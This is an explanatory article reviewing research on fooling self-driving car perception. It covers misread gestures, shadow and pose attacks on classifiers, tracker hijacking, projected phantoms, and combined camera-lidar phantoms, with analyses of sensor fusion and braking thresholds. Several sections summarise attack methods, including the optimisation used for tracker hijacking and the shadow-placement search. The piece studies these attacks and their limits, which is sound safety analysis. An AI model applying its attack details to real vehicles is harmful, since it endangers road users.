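The sequence suggests how a car might recognize a gesture and still fail to follow it. A tracker can delete an object it has not detected for a couple of seconds. If the software stores the instruction to stop as a property of the officer, deleting the officer from the tracker also deletes the instruction. A human driver would keep waiting, because the instruction remains in force until someone cancels it. This is only one possible explanation, since the accounts of the filing describe the car's movements but not its code.

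The case is stronger evidence than a video because the company described it to a regulator and a collision occurred. However, the car moved when it should have stayed still, which is the opposite of phantom braking.

### Obeying the wrong person

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. Software can't use key points to distinguish officers from other people, because key points record only the positions of joints. It would need other clues, such as a uniform, a reflective vest, a nearby police car or the person's position in the junction. Each of these could be missing in a real emergency or present by coincidence.

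It would be reasonable for a self-driving car to obey a "stop" gesture from almost anyone but to require strong evidence of authority before obeying "go". A car that wrongly obeys "stop" usually loses some time and may surprise the driver behind, whereas one that wrongly obeys "go" at a red light may drive into crossing traffic. Obeying strangers who signal "stop" also gives them little new power over a robotaxi, because they can already stop it by stepping into the road.

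Public evidence does not make clear how commercial cars handle this. A useful test would keep the junction and gesture the same and change only the person's clothing and position. This would show whether the car responds to the gesture, the uniform or the whole situation.

### How a person could become a deer

The detector mislabels the person as a deer only if "deer" scores higher than "person" for the whole body. An extra deer appears if the detector just draws a separate box around the hands and labels it "deer". The usual removal of duplicate boxes would not delete that box, because its class differs from that of the box around the person.

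The number of pixels limits how much of the resemblance the detector can use. In an image from a hypothetical camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 1.8-metre person 40 metres away is 90 pixels tall, a pair of hands 40 centimetres across is 20 pixels wide, and a 2-centimetre finger is one pixel wide. At 10 metres, the person is 360 pixels tall and the finger is four pixels wide.

At long range, the fingers are barely visible as separate shapes, so the picture contains little detail that could look like antlers or that clearly shows hands. At short range, the hands are clear, but so are the face, the clothes and the legs. Confusion is perhaps most likely at medium range, or when a wall or parked car hides the body.

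Software can learn to turn hands into animals. Google's installation *ShadowPlay* is designed to recognise people's hand gestures and replace their shadows with animations of the twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac. Developers of driving systems, however, train detectors to find real animals and have no reason to label hands as animals in the training images.

The animal that appears on a dashboard also depends on which icons the manufacturer has drawn. *Tesla to show new animal visualizations*, an undated post about a coming update, claims that Teslas could display only dogs at the time and often showed a dog in place of another animal. If so, a video of a raised hand with a dog on the screen may show little more than that the car detected some kind of animal.

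A Tesla in Yellowstone displayed bison as people and then as dogs, which is the closest documented case to a car displaying people as animals. Some of the dogs were the size of a Labrador and others the size of a pug, with no obvious pattern, according to Cowboy State Daily. The owner didn't report the error to Tesla. He thought it mattered most that the display showed something there, in case the animal crossed the road.

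That view is fair for a large animal beside the road, since a bison labelled as a person still has roughly the right position. An extra deer drawn around someone's hands might also change little, because the car should already be tracking the person there.

### Familiar objects in strange positions

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested whether an unusual position alone can confuse a neural network. They used detailed 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 street items such as traffic lights. They turned and moved each object at random, made an image of it against a plain background, and gave the image to Inception-v3, a photograph classifier with 1,000 possible labels.

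To search for a particular wrong label, they also solved

w* = argmax over w of fₜ(R(w; φ)).

Here w is the object's pose, meaning its position and rotation in three dimensions. R is the software that turns the 3D model into an image, and φ contains everything that stays fixed, such as colour and lighting. The classifier assigns probability fₜ to the chosen wrong label t, and w* is the pose that maximises this probability. The search resembles those for adversarial patterns, except that it changes no colours or textures.

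The classifier correctly identified the typical object in only 3.09% of random poses. It mislabelled a fire truck in unusual positions as a school bus or a fireboat, each time with a score of 0.98. Rotating an object by about 8 to 10 degrees could make a correct answer wrong. Changing the lighting made little difference.

Poor computer graphics do not explain the failures. Alcorn and colleagues first rendered each 3D model in 36 common views, and the classifier labelled 83.23% of those images correctly. They also recreated poses from real photographs online that the classifier had mislabelled.

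Strange poses of objects that fooled one model often fooled others. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet and 75.5% fooled the detector YOLOv3. Adding images of strange poses to the training data did not help much with new objects of the same class, such as a different model of bus.

The 97% error rate does not measure the risk on a road, because most of the test involved vehicles that were tipped over, upside down or seen from above or below. A car rarely meets a bus in such a position, although it may well do so after a crash. The researchers drew the rotation angles evenly from a full circle, so fewer than one random pose in 100 has the vehicle within 10 degrees of upright in both pitch and roll.

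Networks can fail on views that are rare in their training images, even when people easily recognise the object. The experiment suggests that a detector may therefore be less reliable for people holding their hands above their heads with their fingers spread, if its training images contain few people in that posture.

It doesn't follow that the wrong label would be an animal. The 30 objects were rigid, unlike a hand, and did not include people. Inception-v3 also has to choose one of its 1,000 labels for every image. Those labels include more than 100 breeds of dog but none for an ordinary person or a hand, so a classifier of this kind would almost inevitably mislabel a photograph of a hand. A detector in a car has a class for people and can also report nothing.

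The wrong labels also varied widely. Across the 30 objects, Alcorn and colleagues found 990 of the 1,000 possible labels, and the typical object received 240 different wrong labels with high confidence. If an object's label changes as the car approaches, a tracker may never confirm any single label.

### Shadows on road signs

Shadows are another way in which hands could affect a camera image without anyone touching the road or the car. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, tested shadows on road signs. They describe a shadow as a triangle in which the surface keeps its colour but loses lightness:

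L′ = kL.

L is the lightness of a pixel before the shadow falls on it, and L′ is its lightness afterwards. In a collection of real shadow photographs, k averaged 0.43, so less than half of the lightness remained on average.

The attack needs only the classifier's scores. It starts with a group of candidate triangles, tests each one, and moves the corners towards the positions that have worked best so far. It stops when the classifier mislabels the sign. With shadows of average strength, it succeeded for 98.23% of the images in an American set of signs, using about 91 tests per image on average, and for 90.47% in a German set, using about 127. With weak shadows that left 70% of the lightness, the success rates were 72.71% and 66.73%.

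Zhong and colleagues then cast shadows on real signs and moved a camera towards them. To find shadows that would still work as the view changed, they averaged over random changes in brightness, blur and perspective, as in the earlier work on printed signs. They report that the shadows made the classifier misread the signs more than 95% of the time as the camera moved. The tests used a camera and a sign classifier but no driving system.

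The researchers found it difficult to make a shadow produce a chosen wrong label, because a triangular shadow can change the image in only a few ways. They settled for any wrong label and then adjusted the shadow to keep that label stable. Someone using a hand shadow would have even less control over the label.

In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences* (2025), MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues studied shadow attacks over a vehicle's whole approach to a sign. They used the German collection's 1,306 sequences, each with 30 frames recorded as a vehicle approached one sign, and kept 15% of them for the attack. They digitally added a shadow to every frame and searched for a shape and darkness that would fool the classifier throughout the sequence. In one example, the classifier repeatedly identified a "go straight" sign as "turn right".

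A sequence counted as a success only if the classifier was wrong in at least a set number of its frames. The success rate ranged from 52.3% to 87.5%, depending on that number and on the shape of the shadow. This is a better measure for driving than a rate for separate images, because software may combine several frames before it accepts a sign.

Two features of the method make the result less realistic. The researchers cropped every sign from its frame and resized it before classification, a step that Lu and colleagues had criticised in the sticker experiments of 2017. They also enlarged the shadow from frame to frame to imitate a car approaching the sign. But the resizing had already made all the signs the same size, so the shadow grew relative to the sign. A real shadow on a fixed sign would hardly change in the few seconds before a car passes.

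Neither study shows that a hand shadow could make a car detect an animal. Both used classifiers that can output only types of road sign, so "deer" was not a possible output, except perhaps as the picture on a warning sign. The studies do suggest that a hand or a branch could make a classifier misidentify a sign if its shadow happened to fall in the right place.

A hand shadow on the road is unlikely to make a car detect a phantom animal, because the shadow's edges are blurred. The sun is about half a degree across in the sky, so the edge of a shadow blurs by nearly 1 centimetre for every metre between the hand and the surface. If a hand is 2 metres above the road and the sun is halfway up the sky, the shadow falls about 2.8 metres from the hand and its edge blurs by about 2.6 centimetres, which is wider than a finger.

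A shadow on the road looks very flat to a car's camera. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the ground, a metre-long shadow lying 20 metres ahead looks only as tall as an upright object 7 centimetres high. A shadow on a wall would keep its proportions better, and a small lamp at night would give it sharper edges, but lidar would still measure only the wall.

### Gravestones and restaurant signs

The best-known road cases involve ordinary objects that happened to be there. None of them is a controlled test in which someone repeated the same approach and counted the errors.

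| Case | Kind of evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians and a dog displayed in empty cemeteries, 2021 and later | Owners' videos of a Tesla display | Which objects caused the icons, and whether the car would have braked |
| Burger King sign read as a stop sign, 2020 | Owner's video of a Tesla | How often the error occurred, and at what distances |
| Waymo cars stopping for a man in a stop-sign T-shirt | Video | Whether the shirt or the man caused the stops |
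| Driverless car braking for people on a bus advertisement, reported in 2026 | A professor's spoken account, as retold in the press | Whose car it was, when it happened and how the software behaved |

In the cemetery videos, a driver or passenger films the dashboard while the car displays people who aren't visible outside. CleanTechnica's *Can Tesla Vision See Dead People* (2022) describes one in which a Tesla drives slowly past a cemetery and a pedestrian appears on the screen about eight seconds in, then in different parts of it. It also recounts a 2021 case from the Canadian site Driving.ca, in which a TikTok user's uncle drove through a cemetery and his Tesla displayed more than one pedestrian and a dog.

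The usual explanation is that the software classifies upright gravestones as people, which fits the setting. Each icon would then be a real object, mislabeled but shown in its real position. This fits less well with a later video, described in InsideEVs' *I Was NOT Expecting This To Work*, in which the screen showed someone walking a few feet in front of the car. The software could have misjudged a gravestone's distance and displayed it there, but nothing in the video confirms this.

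In the same video, one figure disappeared and reappeared several times. A detection score that stays close to the threshold would cause this. Suppose the detector mistakes a gravestone for a person in 60% of frames, and the frames are independent. Under the invented rule that requires at least four detections in five frames, the gravestone would pass in about a third of five-frame windows, so its figure could easily appear and disappear on the screen.

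Covering the suspected gravestone and driving past again would be a simple test. If the figure appeared in every run without the cover and in none with it, the case that the gravestone caused it would be much stronger. Videos made for entertainment seldom include such a comparison. A sceptical Gizmodo article reported that one Halloween video had about 11 million views. People also choose to film in cemeteries because ghosts make a good story, so the videos can't show whether gravestones produce more phantoms than parking meters or bollards.

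In 2020, a Tesla mistook a real roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign, and this was not the only such error. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Tech Keeps Getting Fooled by the Moon* (Masterson, 2021) also lists billboards and Burger King signs in its headline.

Extra sensors would do little to correct the mistake. A restaurant sign is solid, stands on a post and reflects daylight, so lidar or radar would confirm that a sign is there without showing what it means. A map of known stop signs could help, because the car could flag any stop sign missing from the map as a possible error. But the map would be out of date wherever a road crew had just put up a new stop sign.

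### A stop sign on a shirt

The T-shirt case is harder to fix with a map, because a car also has to obey the stop signs that crossing guards and road workers hold up where no permanent sign exists. A stop sign printed on a T-shirt has the right shape and colour and appears close to where a hand-held sign would be. Checking whether the surroundings suit the sign might not rule it out, because a person is standing behind it.

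In the video, Waymo's driverless (Level 4) cars stopped near the man wearing the shirt. They may have been responding to a person at or near the edge of the road, since a careful robotaxi may slow or stop for a pedestrian who looks ready to cross, whatever they are wearing. Testing whether the shirt mattered would require many passes with the man wearing it and many with him standing in the same place in a plain shirt.

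Even if the shirt did cause the stops, the detection was only partly wrong, because there was a person wearing a picture of a stop sign. The error was to treat the picture as a traffic sign that had to be obeyed, which is similar to obeying a gesture from someone who has no right to direct traffic. Body key points might help distinguish a held sign from a printed one, because a held sign should be close to a wrist, while a picture on a shirt lies between the shoulders and the hips.

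### People on the side of a bus

The bus case involves the most serious reaction, an emergency stop, but its evidence is the weakest. John McDermid, a software expert at the University of York who advises the UK government on automated vehicles, told the story at the Science Media Centre in London. A driverless car had braked hard for life-size people in an advertisement on the side of a bus, apparently because the software registered them as pedestrians in the road. The advertisement was for the 2015 film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*

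Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* attributes the incident to Waymo in its headline, but the article acknowledges that McDermid didn't name the company. He also didn't say when the incident happened. The site seems to have made the connection because Waymo was about to begin trials in London.

The film's date makes that connection doubtful. If the advertisement was new, the car encountered it around 2015. Guessing Headlights notes that Google's self-driving project took the name Waymo only in December 2016, and that people had seen Waymo's cars in London by December 2025. An old advertisement could still have been on the bus, or the car could have belonged to another company or a research group. The published evidence does not show whose car it was.

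The error is plausible because a life-size picture of a person on a bus appears as tall to a camera as a real person at that distance. Lidar would also detect something solid there, so a simple rule that requires both sensors to detect an object might accept the phantom. A projection on an open road is different because lidar detects no object there.

Software could still detect the picture by making better use of the same data. Suppose the bus is 10 metres from a camera mounted 1.5 metres above the road, and the printed feet are half a metre off the ground. If the software assumes that the feet touch the road, it will place the person 15 metres away. A person at that distance would have to be 2.7 metres tall to fill the same part of the image. The lidar points would also form one flat surface extending well beyond the body's outline, and the "pedestrians" would move exactly with the bus.

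McDermid warned that such a stop could surprise the human drivers behind the car. The danger depends on how close they are and how hard the car brakes, but the published account includes neither detail.

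## From a false detection to a braking car, 2019–2026

A false detection changes how a car drives only if the tracker confirms it, sensor fusion keeps it and the planner treats it as relevant. Most of the experiments described so far stopped at the detector and counted frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that every earlier study of physical objects hidden from self-driving cars did the same. Since 2019, a few teams have tested the later steps, mostly with attacks that hide real objects, and some of their conclusions are reversed for phantoms.

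### What the tracker does to an attack

Jia and colleagues calculated that, against a tracker with the typical settings they cite, a hiding attack must fool the detector in 60 consecutive frames before the tracker deletes the object. They concluded that this takes a success rate of at least 98% per frame, which no published attack had reached. Even 98% may not be enough, because if the frames are independent, the chance of 60 successes in a row is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

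Creating a phantom is much easier, because the same tracker confirms a new object after six detections in a row. A creation attack that works in 82% of frames has the same 30% chance of working in all six frames of a given run. At 50%, the chance is only 1.6%, but there are many such runs while a phantom stays in view. The 98% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a poster or a projection has to work.

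Jia and colleagues considered it hard to create or delete a tracked object directly, and looked for a way to move one instead. Their method, tracker hijacking, exploits the way a tracker smooths out errors. The tracker uses an object's position and velocity to predict where the object will be in the next frame, then corrects both values using the new detection. The attack removes the object's real box for a frame or more and puts a false box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the same object and estimates that the object is moving sideways.

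To choose the shift δ, the attacker solves

maximise over δ: M(b + δ, track) subject to M ≤ λ and IoU(b + δ, patch) ≥ γ

Here b is the real box, and M is the matching cost, which rises as a box overlaps less with the tracker's prediction. If the cost exceeds the limit λ, the tracker treats the box as a different object. The last condition requires the false box to overlap the printed patch by at least γ, because a pattern influences the detector most strongly in the area around it. The attacker therefore wants the largest shift that the tracker will still attribute to the original object.

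Suppose, using invented figures, that a false box shifts a parked car half a metre towards the road in one frame, at 30 frames a second. That shift implies a sideways speed of 15 metres a second. If the tracker uses only a tenth of that speed, the tracked car drifts 3 metres in the two seconds before the tracker deletes the track, enough to put it in the next lane. The detector finds the real parked car again during that time, but the tracker starts a new track for it and keeps the old one.

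The researchers tested this on 20 video clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of driving recordings. The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three, it succeeded almost every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only removed the box. The researchers altered recorded video and had full access to the detector. Their method also calculates a separate pattern for each attacked frame, which a printed patch cannot provide. No car braked in the experiment, although the team expected a hijacked track to cause an emergency stop.

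### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

In 2023, Wang and colleagues connected measured detection rates to simulated driving. They chose three published ways of hiding stop signs, including the stickers used by Eykholt and colleagues, and tested five combinations of attack and detector. They printed the signs at full size, put them beside a real road and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. Earlier teams had driven or walked straight at the sign, whereas a car normally passes beside it.

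For each stretch of a few metres, the researchers used at least 400 frames to calculate how often the detector found the sign. They then ran a driving system in a simulator and randomly discarded its stop-sign detections at the measured rates. The system had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo software and a speed controller like the one in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

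The five attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames on average, but the simulated car never drove past the stop line. The attacks mostly worked at long range, where the car did not yet need to react. At 30 mph, for instance, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres away, the detector still found one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker confirmed it in time.

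The highest of those averages, for the sticker attack on YOLO v2, is also less impressive than it looks, as the detection rates behind it show.

| Distance | Unaltered sign detected | Sign with stickers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0.1% or less |

Beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 never detected the sign, with or without the stickers, but the average counts those five stretches as successes for the attack. By the same measure, the detector missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, and the stickers raised that figure by about 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the sign slightly more often with the stickers than without them.

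Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks with the car's behaviour in mind. Their first change concerned the sizes at which the attacker practises. Earlier methods gave every size in the image equal weight, but a car approaching at constant speed spends most of its time far away, where the sign looks small. A sign of width L at distance D has an image width s = Lf/D, where f is the focal length. If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at speed v with a camera that takes η frames a second, the number of frames F before the sign reaches size s is

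F = (D₀ − Lf/s) · η/v, so dF/ds = ηLf / (vs²).

The number of frames at each size therefore falls with the square of the size, and the new design used training images weighted to match. The second change was to concentrate on middle distances, because hiding the sign achieves nothing once the car is too close to stop, and at very long range there is no detection to prevent.

They compared the designs in the six combinations of attack and speed where the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. The original attacks still caused no violations. The first change alone produced violations in 20% of runs on average, the second in 28%, and both together in about 70%. The earlier attacks thus failed partly because they were designed without regard to driving, and their failure doesn't show that trackers make a car safe.

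Stronger braking also reduced violations, because a car that can stop in a shorter distance has more time to detect the sign. In a test at 35 mph with different tracker settings, the original version of one attack caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs when the car braked gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, and in none when it could brake at 6.0.

The team also simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a pattern designed to hide them from a detector. The original pattern caused collisions in about 47% of runs, and a redesigned one in about 82%. The finding that stop-sign attacks had no system-level effects in the first test therefore does not extend to hiding attacks in general.

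The simulation may have understated how effective the attacks would be, because it discarded each detection independently of the others. Real misses come in runs, and trackers drop an object after a run of misses. The simulation also only removed detections, so it did not measure the effect of phantoms. A phantom has to be detected while the car can still respond, but not throughout the approach.

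### Published attacks on commercial cars

*Phantom* projections had already affected the displays and, in one case, the brakes of commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack with printed adversarial patterns on a commercial sign-recognition system. Altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's perception system in real driving. It remained unclear for five years whether such an attack would work on other cars.

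Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), largely the same team that had run the stop-sign simulations, then tested four borrowed or rented car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits and one both, which gave the team five functions to attack.

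The researchers reproduced three published hiding attacks and designed each one using two publicly available detectors, because they had no access to the cars' own software. That made 30 combinations. They drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the stop line for a stop sign and on passing the sign for a speed limit.

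Every car displayed every unaltered sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car also displayed the altered sign every time. In the other two, the attack succeeded in all three runs, both times against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on detectors the attackers had not used to design the attacks.

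These tests give a better picture of commercial cars than any earlier sign experiment, but three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. The low speed also made the sign easier to detect. A car at 5 mph takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, which gives its detector hundreds of frames in which to spot the sign at least once. At 35 mph it would have a seventh as many. The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate includes every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

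One explanation for the failures is that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is gone. The researchers showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. They dropped it from memory only after passing its position, whereas a tracker typically drops an object within three seconds.

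This memory hurts hiding attacks and helps creation attacks. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let xᵢ be the chance that an attack works in stretch i. Wang and colleagues (2024) model the chance of success over the whole approach as

hiding: x₁ · x₂ · … · xₘ

creation: 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₘ)

To hide a sign, the attack has to work in every stretch, but to create one it has to work only once. If the attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, it hides a sign 3.1% of the time and creates one 96.9% of the time.

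The team applied the model to detection rates for two attacks from 2019, one that hides stop signs and one that creates them. On the detector used to design it, the hiding attack worked in an average of 87.1% of frames, but the team's model estimated its success over a whole approach at 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the creation attack. On six other detectors, the figures were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for creation. The hiding attack had looked stronger when measured by the average per frame.

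That is the most direct published argument that phantom signs may be a bigger practical problem than the failed hiding attacks suggest. It rests on a calculation, because the researchers didn't try any creation attacks on the four cars. The calculation treats the stretches as independent and assumes that a car may memorise a sign in as little as a twentieth of a second, although the tests had shown only that one second is enough. Shorter times mean more stretches, which raises the result for creation attacks.

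The argument doesn't apply to pedestrians and animals either. A stop sign stays where it is, so it makes sense for a car to remember one that a lorry has just blocked from view. But dogs move, and a car that kept braking for one it had last detected a minute ago would be useless. For moving objects, the tracker's shorter memory is the one that matters.

### A projector and altered images on one small vehicle

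Most experiments use either a digital attack or a physical one, which makes it hard to compare the two. Nguyen, Lee and Husain ran both kinds on the same hardware in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (March 2026). They used two small research vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, and took their published measurements from the Yahboom.

The vehicle follows a track using a camera as its only sensor. A neural network takes the lower half of each image and outputs a point on the road to aim for, which a controller turns into a steering command. Each run lasted 13 seconds, five undisturbed and then eight under attack, and the team ran ten trials of each attack.

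A projector cast false lane lines onto the track as the phantom. For the digital attacks, software altered the image between the camera and the network. One used the gradient-sign step of 2014, and another used ten smaller steps from a random starting point. A third attack delayed the images without altering them. Steering deviation is the average absolute difference from normal steering, in the vehicle's own steering units.

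| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time per frame | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | −6.5% | +4.0% |
| Gradient-sign step | 0.272 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| Repeated steps | 0.419 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Delayed images | 0.067 | +1,317% | −75.4% |

The projector disturbed the steering about as much as the single gradient step, and with ten trials each, the gap between them is too small to be meaningful. Repeated gradient steps had a larger effect, but they also overloaded the vehicle's computer. The overload probably explains little of the difference, because the delay attack slowed the frame rate even more and barely affected the steering.

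Nguyen and colleagues point out that digital attacks running on the car's own computer use up processing time, which a monitoring program could notice. A projection leaves no such trace, because it changes the road's appearance and the network processes the camera image as usual. They suggest detecting projections by comparing the camera with other sensors or checking whether road markings stay consistent over time, but they did not test any defence.

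The digital attacks made large changes to the images. The gradient step corresponds to about 57 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image, compared with fewer than two in the experiments of 2013. The repeated attack was also oddly designed. Its ten steps could change each value by at most a tenth of the permitted range, while its random starting point could use the whole range, so much of the disturbance may have been noise. A better-tuned digital attack might have had a stronger effect with a smaller disturbance.

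For road cars, a vehicle like this can show that a projected image can pass through a real camera and a real network and change a steering command within a few frames. This is useful because simulations often leave out the camera. But the vehicle has no object detector, tracker or second sensor, so nothing in it could have rejected the false lines. The team projected no obstacle and measured no braking. It also recorded the steering command but not the path, so the results don't show how far the vehicle left its lane.

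Speed is another difference. At 2 metres a second, a camera taking 30 frames a second records 15 images per metre, and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops the vehicle in 33 centimetres. At 60 km/h, the camera records fewer than two images per metre, and the vehicle needs 23 metres to stop with the same braking. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to larger vehicles with several sensors and different controls.

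### One sensor's alarm or the agreement of two

A car with both a camera and lidar may be able to reject projected lines or a projected person, depending on how it combines the data. In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, and the designer can set an explicit rule for combining the lists. The simplest rules are to accept an object that either sensor detects or to require that both detect it.

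Suppose that the camera misses 5% of real pedestrians and the lidar misses 10%. In situations with nothing there, the camera reports a phantom 2% of the time and the lidar 1%. If the errors are independent, the rules compare as follows. (All of these rates are invented.)

| Rule | Real pedestrians missed | Phantoms accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 5% | 2% |
| Lidar only | 10% | 1% |
| Accept either | 0.5% | 2.98% |
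| Require both | 14.5% | 0.02% |

Requiring both sensors to agree removes nearly all the phantoms, but the car then misses about one pedestrian in seven. Accepting a detection from either sensor cuts the misses to one in 200 but lets in more phantoms than either sensor would alone.

A less crude method weighs the evidence. Each report, or the lack of one, changes the odds that a pedestrian is there:

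odds after = odds before × (camera likelihood ratio) × (lidar likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio of a sensor result is how often the sensor gives that result when a pedestrian is present, divided by how often it does so when none is. With the rates above, a camera detection multiplies the odds that a pedestrian is present by 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, and a lidar detection multiplies them by 0.90/0.01 = 90. A lidar reading with no detection multiplies them by 0.10/0.99, or about a tenth.

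Suppose the odds of a pedestrian at a given spot are 1 to 1,000 before any sensor data arrives. A camera-only car that detects one there should put the probability at 4.5%. If the car also has lidar, the probability rises to 81% when the lidar detects the pedestrian too and drops to 0.5% when it doesn't. When a working lidar detects nothing, that is strong evidence that a projected figure isn't a real pedestrian, but the evidence is much weaker in thick fog, where lidar misses far more. A good fusion system therefore has to account for how reliable each sensor is at that moment.

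Early fusion has no such explicit rule. In the common design that Khan and Hasan describe, software projects each lidar point onto the camera image and attaches the image features at that pixel to the point, such as a score for "person". A network then looks for objects in the enriched points. How the network handles a conflict between the sensors depends on its training, so an engineer can't simply switch it to "require both". The projection also needs precise calibration, because an error in the camera's assumed position would match every point to the wrong pixel.

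Khan and colleagues note that late fusion is more modular but open to attacks that deceive each sensor separately. In the table, the chance of a phantom passing the "both" rule is 2% times 1% only if the two errors are independent, which they are not when one attacker causes both. Accidental errors can also be linked, as with the life-size pictures of people on the side of a bus.

### A phantom in camera and lidar data at once

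Khan and Hasan's Cross-Modal Phantom, published in April 2026, attempts to make a car's camera and lidar detect the same nonexistent object. It describes a hypothetical roadside attacker who projects infrared light for the camera while interfering with the lidar, so that the false lidar points line up with the false image. The two signals have to fall within the same cycle of the fusion software, which lasts tens of milliseconds, and stay aligned as the car moves.

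They tested the attack on 400 edited scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, without building any of this equipment. Half the scenes contained a phantom car and half a phantom pedestrian. Each phantom stood 20 to 40 metres ahead and consisted of a picture pasted into the camera image and a matching cluster of lidar points. The attack counted as a success if the detector, based on PointPillars, reported the right class at the intended place with a score above 0.5.

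It did so for 176 of the 200 cars (88%) and 166 of the 200 pedestrians (83%), or 85.5% overall. The successful cars scored 0.75 on average, but the pedestrians only 0.56. A slightly stricter threshold might therefore have removed many of the phantom pedestrians, along with some real ones.

I̶t is harder to say what the 85.5% measures.

The researchers took their phantoms from recordings of real cars and people in other scenes, so a detector that recognised every real object would also have accepted almost every copy. A high rate of detected phantoms therefore mainly shows that the detector works. PointPillars usually uses only lidar, and the study did not test the false lidar points alone, so it does not show how much the pasted picture contributed, if anything.

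The experiment does support a narrower point, that a system has little basis for rejecting false data from two sensors when they match in class, position and time. It is unknown whether anyone can produce such data on a road. In their survey, Khan and colleagues list several obstacles: car cameras filter out most infrared light, a strong beam can saturate the image instead of drawing a picture, and false lidar points need exact timing. Each test also covered only a single moment, so it did not require a tracker to confirm the phantom or a car to respond.

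The survey shows why better evidence is scarce. Of its 48 studies from 2019 to 2025, only seven investigate attacks on sensor fusion, and most of those interfere with just one sensor. Only 15 include real-world tests, and even fewer vary the weather or the light. None examines an attack that degrades a sensor gradually, for instance by corrupting its calibration, which would be harder to notice than a sudden phantom.

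Khan and colleagues also count 16 studies that propose fusion as a defence but give no evidence that it would stop the attack in question. They attribute the gaps to practical problems: a coordinated test needs expensive equipment, a closed track and several kinds of expertise; commercial fusion software is secret; and the usual simulators can't reproduce the physics of a laser striking a sensor.

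### When braking is worth the risk

Even a perfect fusion system would give the planner only a probability, and the planner has to decide what to do with it. Let p be the probability that the object is real, C_false the cost of braking for nothing and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real object. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_false, and driving on has an expected cost of p · C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when

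p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If hitting a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake once the probability that a pedestrian is there reaches 1%, even though 99 in 100 stops at that threshold would be needless. This gives some support to the "better safe than sorry" rule that Nassi and colleagues suspected was behind a Tesla's braking for a projected person.

In the fusion example above, the camera-only car would brake at 4.5%, while the car whose lidar detected nothing would drive on at 0.5%. The second car's better evidence lets it avoid braking for the phantom without using a less cautious threshold.

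The threshold moves with the costs, as these invented figures show.

| Situation | C_false | C_miss | Brake above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, nobody behind | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Small animal, nobody behind | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Pedestrian, car close behind | 11 | 99 | 10% |
| Small animal, car close behind | 11 | 4 | 73% |

The last two rows are too simple, because a car close behind may hit yours whether or not the object ahead is real. If braking does harm c in either case and prevents the collision ahead, it is worthwhile only when p · C_miss > c, or p > c/C_miss. For the pedestrian, this threshold is 11/99, or about 11%, close to the figure in the table. For the small animal, it is 11/4, which no probability can exceed, so the car should never brake hard for it, even when it is certainly there.

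Cars can also slow down gently while they collect more evidence. Suppose that this carries a penalty of 0.1 if the object is a phantom and reduces the penalty for hitting a real pedestrian from 99 to 60. If no one is behind the car, gentle braking is best when the probability that the pedestrian is real is between about 0.26% and 1.5%, and hard braking is best above that. A phantom may therefore cause many small slowdowns for every emergency stop, and a study that counted only full stops would miss them.

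A low threshold makes it easier to stop a car with a phantom pedestrian and harder to hide a real one. An attacker using a phantom has to raise the estimated probability to just 1%, while one who wants the car to hit a real pedestrian has to push the estimate below 1% and keep it there. The calculation also requires real probabilities, and a detector's raw confidence scores may not be real probabilities.

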